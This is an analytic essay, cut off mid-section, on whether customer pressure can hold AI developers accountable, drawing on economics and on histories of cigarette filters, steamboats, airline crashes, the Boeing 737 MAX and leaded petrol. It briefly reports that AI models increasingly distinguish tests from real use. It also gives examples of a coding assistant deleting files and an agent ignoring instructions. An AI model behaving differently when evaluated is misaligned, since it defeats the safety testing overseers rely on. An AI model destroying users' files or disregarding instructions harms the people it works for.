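# Whether customers can hold profit-driven AI companies to account, and what happened with earlier powerful technologies

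## How customers could hold an AI company to account

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell access to individuals, businesses and governments. Like other companies, they need to win and keep customers. Many people reasonably expect this to make them careful, since customers stop paying for a product that hurts them. People expected the same of the companies behind steamboats, leaded petrol, cars and other powerful technologies, and they were more accurate about some than about others.

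A company is accountable to its customers if it changes its conduct because they can refuse to pay for or use its products when it behaves badly. Companies also face regulation and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm they cause, and the people who run them may also not want to hurt anyone. But customers can act without waiting for a legislature or a court, so people place much of their hope in them where laws are few or weak.

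### Customers, users and bystanders

The person who pays for an AI system is often not the person who uses it, and the person it harms may be neither. A customer is whoever pays, whether a subscriber, a business, a government, or an advertiser on a free service. A user may not have paid for the product or chosen it. For example, an office worker whose employer bought a chatbot licence is a user but not a customer. A bystander is someone harmed by the product who neither bought nor used it.

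*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that courts use to estimate the risk an accused person poses before trial. If the software is biased, the harm falls mostly on the accused, who had no say in the purchase. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the sale and so is missing from the price. Most products have small externalities. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles because of a possible fault in the brake calipers, and Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Pedestrians have at least as much reason as the car's owner to care about its brakes, but they have no say in which car the owner buys.

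### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a firm disappoints them. They can exit, by switching to a rival or giving up the product altogether, or they can use voice, by complaining or campaigning to change it. People usually rely on exit in markets and voice in politics, though most real disputes involve some of each.

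Leaving and complaining affect each other, and not always to the customer's benefit. A complaint carries more weight when the customer could leave. But where leaving is easy, fewer people stay to complain, and Hirschman noticed that the first to leave are often those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. He also described how leaving can fail in a market full of competitors. If every firm's product has the same flaw, dissatisfied customers move from firm to firm, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and no manager sees a worrying change in sales.

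The power to exit also varies widely. A paying customer who leaves takes money away at once. A user of a free service takes away only attention, which matters to the company only to the extent that advertisers pay for it. An employee may be unable to leave without changing jobs. Bystanders have nothing to exit from, so they must rely on voice and the courts.

### How repeat business can enforce quality

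A firm that could get away with shoddy work today may still do good work because it wants to sell again tomorrow. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed away every other motive, so in their model no court enforces the contract and managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they know who made the product and can talk to each other at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never buys from it again.

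Even then the firm may cheat. If an honest firm earns a profit of *m* in every period, that endless stream is worth *m/r* today at an interest rate of *r*. A firm that cheats by selling poor goods at the price of good ones earns a larger profit *c*, but only once, and that profit is worth *c/(1 + r)* today. Honesty pays when *m/r* is greater than *c/(1 + r)*, which means *c/m* is less than *(1 + r)/r*. At 5% interest, *(1 + r)/r* is 21, so the firm stays honest as long as cheating earns less than 21 times one period's honest profit.

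A firm fails this test under textbook perfect competition, because price falls until it only just covers cost. *m* is then zero, and the firm has no future profit to lose, so it will always cheat. Buyers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay for promised quality and the good product never reaches the market. The main result is that customers can rely on quality only where they pay more than the product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". It need not make the firm rich, because firms compete for it by spending on things such as a brand, advertising or specialised equipment, which lose their value if the firm cheats and its customers leave.

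The following invented example of an AI company does not assume that every customer finds out and leaves. Suppose the company's future profits are worth $1 billion today (at 5% interest, that is $50 million a year forever). Skimping on safety would save it $50 million once, and there is a 50% chance that customers find out. If 5% of them would then leave for good, the expected loss is $25 million (half of $50 million), so the company profits by skimping. If 20% would leave, the expected loss is $100 million, which is more than it saves. The company breaks even if 10% would leave.

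This calculation doesn't include the size of the harm. A failure that ruins a thousand lives costs the company no more than one that ruins ten if the same share of customers leaves. The result also depends heavily on customers leaving for good. If the 20% come back after a year, the company has a 50% chance of losing a fifth of one year's profit, about $10 million. That is an expected loss of $5 million, which is less than the company saves by skimping.

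### What has to be true for it to work

Whether 5% or 20% of customers leave depends on several conditions. The most basic is that the buyer is the person harmed. Customers sometimes leave out of sympathy for a stranger, but the repeat-business argument gives them no reason to.

Buyers must also be able to see the harm and trace it to its maker. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that when buyers cannot tell one firm's output from another's, every firm in the industry loses sales over one firm's poor work. Each firm then bears only a small part of the cost of its own poor work, and quality falls. The same problem arises with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is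 remain limited. Someone who loses savings to an AI-written message will rarely know which company's model wrote it.

Customers also need to be able to change suppliers without losing much. The money, time or data they lose by moving is called the switching cost, and they may put up with a good deal of bad conduct to avoid it.

Finally, the harm has to be small enough to learn from. Customers discipline a firm after something has gone wrong, so somebody has to be hurt first, which is tolerable with a bad restaurant. Askell and colleagues argue that waiting to see which AI systems fail leaves both consumers and the public exposed, and that this is worst where a failure is irreversible or catastrophic. They add that a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a disaster would cost society a hundred times what the company is worth, the company has reason to treat it as costing only what the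 company is worth.

Klein and Leffler identified a related limit. If a firm and its customers both know which period will be the firm's last, no price premium is high enough to keep quality up in that period, because the firm has no later sales to lose. Customers then expect poor quality in the last period, which removes the firm's reason to maintain quality in the period before it, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this. A firm that thinks it is making its final move has less reason to maintain quality than one that expects to be selling to the same people in ten years.

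### Cigarette filters and a quality that nobody could check

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers discover a product's quality by using it. But buyers cannot judge the quality of some products even after using them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these products credence goods in a 1973 article. For example, a patient whose surgeon recommended an operation may never learn whether it was necessary. The cigarette filter is a particularly clear case because smokers bore the harm themselves, cared about it, and acted on their concern in enormous numbers.

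Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer grew stronger in the early 1950s, and manufacturers responded with filters. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) reports that filter cigarettes had 1.4% of US sales in 1952 and over 40% by the end of the decade. Early filter brands made explicit health claims. Customer pressure worked in this case. Buyers wanted something safer and chose what they bought accordingly, and the entire industry redesigned its product within a few years.

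Buyers could not check whether filtered cigarettes were any safer. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine and will puff harder or smoke more to get it. Cummings and colleagues found that the companies knew this. Philip Morris's director of research and development observed in 1961 that smokers who switched to high-filtration cigarettes all too often ended up smoking more of them to get the same delivery. A 1976 Brown & Williamson memo said that the smoker of a filtered cigarette was getting at least as much nicotine and tar as from an unfiltered one, even though he had given up unfiltered cigarettes for the sake of his health.

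With "low tar" cigarettes, manufacturers added a number to the claim. Laboratories measured tar with a smoking machine, which puffs in a fixed way. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that air diluted the smoke and the machine recorded less tar. People smoke differently from the machine, and according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, smokers of ventilated cigarettes generally inhale no less smoke. Australian health authorities nonetheless began publishing machine readings in 1967, and packets there carried them until 2006. Customers therefore had officially backed information, but it did not show how much tar they would inhale.

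Experts did little better than smokers for a long time. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* describes a 1966 US Public Health Service review, which concluded that lower tar and nicotine probably meant less harm. Some later studies did find less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes. Cummings and colleagues doubt that the filters were the reason, because filtered cigarettes also contained less tobacco. In 1960, the six filtered brands they examined held between 0.83 and 0.94 grams per cigarette, and the three unfiltered brands held between 0.95 and 1.00. Their evidence is limited to company documents on nine brands and does not measure how people smoked. If they are right, any small gain in safety came from a design feature that manufacturers treated as a trade secret, so buyers could not have used it to choose a brand.

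The belief that filters make cigarettes safer has persisted even though the evidence no longer supports it. *Filter presence and tipping paper color influence consumer perceptions of cigarettes* cites surveys in which most current and former smokers thought filtered cigarettes were safer. Filters also helped the industry keep its customers. A frightened smoker in 1955 might have exited the market by giving up cigarettes, and every manufacturer would have lost a sale. *The World Health Organization's World No Tobacco Day 2020 Campaign* describes how companies promoted filters and "light" brands as an alternative to quitting. Many smokers who might have quit switched brands instead.

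### The cost of non-adoption

Customers can discipline a whole industry by threatening to give up its product altogether instead of switching to a competitor. This threat is credible only if they can do without the product. That depends on what a person, firm or country would lose by refusing the technology, including what it would lose to rivals who adopt it. With cigarettes, the loss is mostly the misery of quitting. The loss from refusing a tool that makes its users more productive depends heavily on whether everyone else adopts it.

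Take an invented accountancy firm that has as many clients as it can serve and makes $1 million a year. An AI tool would save it $100,000 a year. While no competitor has the tool, refusing it costs the firm that saving and nothing more. Then its competitors adopt the tool and return a set of accounts in a day instead of a week, and any firm without it loses three clients in ten. Refusing now costs $400,000 a year: the forgone saving, plus the $300,000 of profit that left with the clients. Nothing about the tool has changed. If the partners thought it unsafe before, they have the same grounds for thinking so now, and a much stronger reason to buy it anyway. (The cost need not rise in every trade. Some clients may prefer a firm that does without AI, and a refuser can advertise for them.)

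The accountants can still choose among AI suppliers, so a supplier that is clearly worse than the others risks losing their business. If all the suppliers skimp to about the same degree, switching accomplishes nothing. Only giving up AI altogether would hurt the industry, and the accountants can no longer afford to do that. They are then like Hirschman's circulating customers, except that they cannot leave the market. Heavy use of a product is therefore weak evidence that its users are content with it.

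### The case for and against market discipline of AI developers

The optimistic case is that customers want safe products. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, define a safe AI system as one that reliably works as intended, which is a large part of what any customer pays for. A coding assistant that deletes the files it was supposed to edit is a bad product, and so is an agent that ignores its instructions. A developer that wants revenue therefore has to work hard to make its systems follow instructions, whatever its managers believe about the long-term dangers of AI. If customers can learn how safe a product is, they will refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to protect its reputation. The industry as a whole may have a similar incentive, since Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse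 and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption.

Klein and Leffler's model, which predates today's AI companies, gives two more reasons for optimism. A firm needs a smaller price premium to stay honest if customers expect its sales to grow, because it has more future sales to lose. Specialised investment also acts as a deposit that the firm loses if its customers leave, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Data centres are a weaker deposit than a brand, though, because they can serve another tenant if the first one fails.

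But doing what the buyer asks is only part of safety. Askell and colleagues list security, meaning limited potential for misuse, as a separate requirement, and the buyer may be the one who misuses the product. Their example is facial recognition, which Microsoft warned could be used to violate people's privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards cost money, and a buyer who wants the technology for surveillance would rather not have them. Without liability or regulation, even a developer that sincerely wants to build safeguards may find them unprofitable. Microsoft responded by asking for regulation that would bind everyone.

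Customers also lack information, a problem that Askell and colleagues emphasized in 2019. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and customers similarly cannot evaluate large machine-learning models, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. The developer itself may not know how safe its system is. A company that is overconfident about its system will underinvest in safety without cheating anybody, and the threat of losing customers does little to make it address a risk it does not believe in. Published tests could help, but Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The smoking machine had a comparable defect, because it tested cigarettes under conditions that differed from actual smoking.

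Many of the people whom AI might harm also take no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues mention workers displaced by automation, people who can no longer trust what they read online, and future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. Some of these harms are so diffuse that no single company could be said to have caused them. A model may also do damage before any customer has bought it.

Customers need competition so that they can switch companies, but competition can also make developers less careful. When developers race to be first, one that cuts its safety work moves ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the invented example above, suppose that skimping on safety saves $50 million and also brings the product out early enough to earn an extra $300 million. The company now gains $350 million by skimping, so 70% of its customers, instead of 10%, would have to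 leave for good to make skimping unprofitable. A developer may dislike this and still prefer skimping to coming last. Askell and colleagues call it a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each has a reason not to be.

They raise the obvious objection that being early is also very lucrative in pharmaceuticals, yet drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces, which together have pushed the cost of failure back onto companies in older industries. So they count customers as one of several safeguards there. They also concede that the advantage of being first may be small in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

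People disagree most about what would happen if progress were very rapid. Askell and colleagues argue that if one company could leap years ahead of its rivals, the value of doing so would depend little on customer feedback, because the company could use its AI system to undermine competitors or seize resources. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the company would be in its last period, with no repeat business to protect. No one knows whether anything like this will happen. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows down, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. An optimist about customers has to assume either one of the slower paths or a company that cares about more than money. Askell and colleagues think most companies do care about more than money, but they treat them as purely profit-seeking to study something close to the worst case.

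Law supplied little of the missing pressure when Askell and colleagues wrote. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements. How much customers can do in the meantime depends on how many leave after a failure and whether they stay away. Neither the 1981 model nor the 2019 paper measures this.

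## Steamboats and airliners, where passengers could see the danger

A boiler explosion or a plane crash kills people who bought tickets, and newspapers report it the next day. Steamboat and airline passengers could therefore respond to the danger by not buying tickets, an option that a pedestrian in front of a car with bad brakes does not have. Economists have measured how many air passengers stay away after a crash and how soon they come back.

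### Why boilers burst and passengers went on boarding

Most steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the early 19th century used high-pressure engines, which were light, cheap and powerful enough to push a boat upstream. The boiler was a long cylinder of riveted iron plates. Poor iron could give way, and river mud could settle inside and make the plates overheat. Low water was a particular danger. The engine usually drove the pump that filled the boiler, so when a boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept boiling water away. Metal with no water against it softened in the heat, and the steam could then tear it open. A weight held the safety valve shut until the pressure rose too high, but an engineer who wanted more speed could add more weight.

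Steamboat explosions killed thousands of people over the century. Passengers knew about them but boarded anyway because the alternatives were much worse. Before steam, people travelled upriver by keelboat, which crews poled and dragged against the current, and the journey from New Orleans to Louisville took months. By the 1850s a steamboat could do it in about a week. A merchant who refused to use steamboats would have lost his trade to merchants who did.

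Passengers could still choose among boats, but they could not tell which boiler was sound. Even the engineer could be unsure how much water his boiler held, since he judged the level by opening small taps to see whether water or steam came out. Passengers could tell which boat was fastest, though, and many enjoyed speed for its own sake and urged captains to race. To attract these passengers, captains had a reason to run fast, which often meant running at higher pressure.

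### What Congress required in 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. It required owners to have boilers inspected every six months and hulls every year, and to employ skilled engineers. If a boiler burst and hurt someone, courts would now presume negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But the law did not define a sound boiler or a skilled engineer, and boilers kept exploding.

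The Act of 1852 was much more specific about passenger steamers. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year, so passengers could now rely on their checks. They had to fill the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The Act also limited working pressure, required a safety valve that the crew could not reach, and made pilots and engineers hold licences, which inspectors could take away.

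The engineers who worked beside the boilers also wanted change. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a discussion on the gCaptain maritime forum, quotes a union history in which harsh conditions, fires and deadly explosions drove steamboat engineers to form an association in Buffalo in 1854. It also quotes a passage on the steamboat Acts that credits the steam engine with changing attitudes towards government regulation.

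Explosions on passenger boats became less common after 1852, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed, because boilermakers were also learning from experience and railways were taking passengers off the rivers. Inspection did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had passed an inspection that month, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people. It was carrying over 2,000, several times its legal capacity, and most were Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. The army had paid for their passage and put them on the boat, so these users had not chosen the boat or the crowding.

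### How long passengers stay away after a crash

On 25 May 1979 an engine broke off the left wing of an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people aboard and two on the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, withdrew the DC-10's certificate, and The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the plane was grounded for 37 days. Passengers had an unusually clear warning about this particular aircraft.

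*After the Crash* (Barnett and LoFaso, 1983) tested whether passengers avoided the DC-10 when it returned to service after a crash. It compared airlines' market shares on 18 routes in the six months before the crash and the six months after, adjusting for other factors that could have affected traffic, and found no detectable resistance to the plane. *Fear of Flying* (Rose, 1991), a review of economic research on airline safety, notes that the study had no data on fares, so airlines could in principle have kept their passengers by cutting prices. Rose thinks this unlikely, because a study of a later DC-10 crash found no sign of such discounts.

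That crash happened at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used travel agencies' reservations data, which can pick up a reaction that lasts only days. Passengers did react this time. Rose reports that in an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 routes, about one in three people who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 flight in the first two weeks avoided the plane. Within eight weeks, DC-10 bookings had recovered to within 10% of their earlier level.

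Passengers might blame the airline more than the aircraft, since the airline's name is on the ticket. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared how many passengers each airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would have carried without the crash. They found almost no effect for crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation, airlines lost a total of about 10 to 15% of one month's traffic over four months. Most of the loss came in the first two months, and the estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

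The repeat-business argument depends on customers leaving for good, and these passengers did not. An airline that loses 15% of one month's revenue loses 1.25% of a year's. At 5% interest, that one-time loss costs as much as losing one customer in 1,600 forever. The hypothetical AI company would have had to lose one customer in ten before skimping became unprofitable.

The passengers an airline lost after a crash do not seem to have switched to safer competitors. Rose reports that other airlines gained little or nothing, even after the eight deadliest crashes. That would mean most people who avoided the airline did not fly at all, but she doubts this and suspects the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

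### What a crash costs the airline and its insurers

The fall in an airline's share price after a crash also measures the punishment, because it reflects the profits investors expect the airline to lose. Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. Rose puts the average loss at about $12 million in 1990 dollars. If a crash killed 100 people, that would be about $120,000 per death.

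Insurance pays most of the direct costs of a crash, so the loss in share value comes largely on top of compensation to families. Borenstein and Zimmerman still judged that loss quite small compared with the total cost to society.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, asked whether investors punish an airline more when a crash is its fault. They divided 56 accidents from 1964 to 1987 into 34 that they attributed to pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not to blame. After pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other crashes, shares fell about half as much, and the fall could have been due to chance. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not penalise an airline for a crash it did not cause. Rose is less sure, because a statistical test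 could not rule out that investors reacted the same way to both kinds of crash.

Mitchell and Maloney also worked out how much of the loss in share value came from higher insurance premiums. After a crash that was its own fault, an airline paid extra for liability cover over the next five years, totalling about 90% of one year's premium before the crash. Including higher premiums for the aircraft itself, the cost averaged about $10 million, or a third to a half of that loss. Insurers can study an airline's record in a way that passengers never will, and they take a crash into account for longer than two months.

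Estimates of the business airlines lost after crashes are well above the fall in their share value. Rose calculates that the 13 crashes after deregulation cost each airline over $100 million in revenue on average, though this estimate is extremely uncertain. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the lost demand at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. Lower costs would explain little of the gap, because an airline saves little by flying a plane with empty seats. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that managers can learn much from share prices. They found large movements after accidents but attributed them to investors who treat airline shares as a short-term investment.

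A weak reaction does not prove that reputation is useless. Crashes are so rare that one more is little evidence of which airline is dangerous, and a sensible passenger might ignore it. Rose points out that the results would look much the same whether airlines were so afraid of losing their reputations that they never took the risk, or passengers weren't paying attention.

### The plane that needed no simulator

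Airlines, rather than passengers, usually choose the aircraft, and they employ people who understand what they are buying. They have much more influence over a manufacturer than passengers do, and with the Boeing 737 MAX they used it to ask for something that made the plane more dangerous.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It was the latest version of the 737, and airlines already had thousands of pilots qualified on the previous version, the 737 NG. If those pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, the airlines would have to pay for it and wait for a slot. In January 2020 American Airlines had only one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the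 Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Southwest, the first US customer, got Boeing's promise in writing in December 2011. The committee gives two slightly different accounts of the terms. In one, Boeing would cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. In the other, Boeing would pay $1 million per plane if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably, and would also cover some of the training costs. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so breaking the promise would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

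Boeing also assured other airlines that their pilots would need only limited training. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided on the training, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots who flew the NG would need no simulator course. The MAX's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding such a course was a "design objective". The committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature, partly because it would have added costs and might have triggered simulator training.

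It also affected what Boeing told pilots about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing recognised early that MCAS might lead the FAA to demand simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

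In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training pilots on a computer instead of in a simulator, and estimated that the training would take about two hours.

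In 2017, before anyone had died, some foreign airlines asked about simulator training. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 persuaded one of them to drop the request, and he later wrote to a colleague that his efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people on board. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

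A simulator course might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing assumed that pilots would handle an MCAS failure easily, so it might have left that failure out of the course. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was also a serious design fault regardless of the training. Boeing and the FAA blamed the crews to some extent, and airlines had an ordinary reason to want two similar planes, since letting any pilot fly either one saves money. But the committee makes a good case that the sales promise gave Boeing's managers a reason to play down any new system that might need explaining.

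Nor could the airlines always see what they had bought. Boeing was supposed to fit every MAX with an alert that warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. But the software made the alert depend on an optional display that most airlines had not bought, which left it dead on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it three years later, and did not tell its customers until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 planes with a dead alert. Lion Air had not bought the display, and its manual described the alert as if it worked. (Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert essential to safety, but Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had denied the crew useful information.)

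### What the crashes cost Boeing

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX. In January 2020 Boeing told investors that it expected the crisis to cost more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines that could not use or receive their planes. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. About $1.8 billion of that was for its airline customers, so the settlement and the $18 billion estimate overlap.

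These penalties are far larger than any in the earlier crash studies, but most of the cost came from the grounding. Airlines claimed compensation because regulators had forbidden them to fly the planes. Without the order, many would probably have kept flying the MAX, as they did between the two crashes.

An airline that had lost faith in Boeing could not easily leave. Only Airbus made a similar range of large jets in similar numbers, and at the end of 2019 it had a backlog of nearly 7,500 planes, almost nine years of production at that year's rate of 863 deliveries. An airline that flew 737s would also have had to retrain its pilots on a different aircraft, which would have cost more than the simulator sessions it had hoped to avoid. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Airlines did cancel hundreds of MAX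 orders in 2020, but by then the pandemic had reduced demand for flights and many no longer needed new planes.

### Why crashes led to stronger discipline in aviation

Flying has nevertheless become very safe. Rose cites a calculation that a passenger on a US domestic jet faced a 1 in 2.5 million risk of dying on each flight between 1971 and 1978, and 1 in 7.4 million between 1979 and 1986. Customers who return within two months probably did not cause this improvement alone. Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. Passengers choosing a flight have had little like the safety ratings that car buyers can consult.

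Publicity probably helped make airliners safer. Rose reproduces a count of front-page stories in the *New York Times* over a year from October 1988. The paper ran 51 on the dangers of commercial jets and seven on cancer, or about 138 stories per thousand jet deaths and 0.02 per thousand cancer deaths. Rose suggests that this preoccupation may ultimately explain the high standards of US airlines. But steamboat explosions were also notorious for decades, and that publicity did not make the boats safe.

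Air accident investigators provided a reliable account of who was at fault, which steamboat passengers mostly lacked. After the Chicago crash, investors at first blamed the DC-10's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, whose shares fell by about 10%, or roughly $100 million, in four days. They fell by about as much again when the FAA grounded the plane. The shares recovered at least part of the loss as evidence emerged that poor maintenance was the likely cause. Without such findings, investors and insurers would have to guess whom to punish, and a careful company could suffer for another's mistakes.

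The same crash gives some idea of how much regulators contributed. Shares in American Airlines fell about 2% after the crash, too little to distinguish from chance, and 5.3% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate. Shares in other airlines that flew the plane fell 2.9% on that news, while shares in airlines without DC-10s didn't fall. Investors seem to have worried more about an idle fleet and expensive repairs than about losing nervous passengers.

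Some evidence points the other way. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) estimated that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the soundness of its aircraft, and argued that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of the loss. Rose replies that the 1979 DC-10 crash may explain much of this average. Chalk's data showed no significant loss for Boeing or Lockheed.

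Small commuter airlines offer a better test of regulation, because the FAA tightened their rules in the late 1970s. It required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and maintenance, and, for the first time, a minimum list of equipment. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. A commercial partner may also have improved safety before the rules changed. Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger jet carrier, matched the jets' safety record during the 1970s, when commuters in general were much more dangerous. Rose takes this as a sign that an airline's spending on safety matters. A plausible reason for their record is that Allegheny would not let a small partner endanger passengers who thought they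 were flying with Allegheny.

Regulation also limited the damage that competition could do. Accident rates kept falling after the US government deregulated fares in 1978 but left the FAA's safety rules in force. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents overall. Many people had feared that airlines would cut corners on safety after deregulation, and the fear had some basis. In an earlier study of 35 US airlines, Rose found that a five-percentage-point rise in profit margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not have held for the largest. It fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a company with little future profit has little to lose by cheating, although an airline short of cash might also be unable to afford safety work.

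So regulators probably impose most of the discipline on aircraft manufacturers. It is less clear who imposes most of it on airlines, but insurers accounted for up to half of the penalty that investors expected after a pilot-error crash, and passengers' reactions were too brief to explain much of the rest.

Regulators can also fail, especially when the manufacturer and its customers want the same thing. Boeing and the airlines both stood to save money if the FAA accepted two hours of computer-based training for MAX pilots, and it did. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the agency estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet and kill over 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed three months later.

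## Leaded petrol and the people who never bought it

For most of the 20th century, drivers bought petrol with lead in it because it made their engines run better. The lead came out of the exhaust, and everyone nearby breathed it, including people who had never owned a car. Nobody could avoid the lead by refusing to buy the petrol, whereas a passenger who feared the DC-10 could book a flight on another plane.

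### What lead did for the driver

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark sets it alight. The flame should spread smoothly from the spark plug. But squeezing heats the mixture, and some of it may ignite by itself before the flame arrives. Drivers hear this as a metallic knocking or "pinging". Knock wastes power and can damage the engine. It also limits how tightly engineers can compress the mixture, and higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock.

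On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, the engine immediately ran more quietly and produced more power. A few grams per gallon were enough. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell the additive as "Ethyl", leaving the word "lead" out of the name.

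Leaded petrol gave drivers a smoother, more powerful engine for very little money. The lead also corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so drivers paid something for repairs. Most of the damage to health fell on other people, who inhaled the lead, swallowed it in dust and ate it in food. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) call leaded petrol a classic externality.

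Better information would not have solved this problem. A driver in a town with 50,000 similar cars might know exactly what lead does and care only about her own children. If she switches to unleaded petrol, she pays more for fuel and removes one part in 50,000 of the lead that the town's cars emit, so her children breathe almost the same air as before.

### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

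The workers who made the additive, tetraethyl lead, were the first to die. In concentrated form, it enters the body through the skin and lungs and damages the brain. Five workers died at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey in 1924, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of those affected had convulsions. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts hundreds of poisoned refinery workers and at least 17 deaths. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and the Ethyl company suspended sales in May 1925.

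Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about a slower kind of poisoning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave that April. He predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

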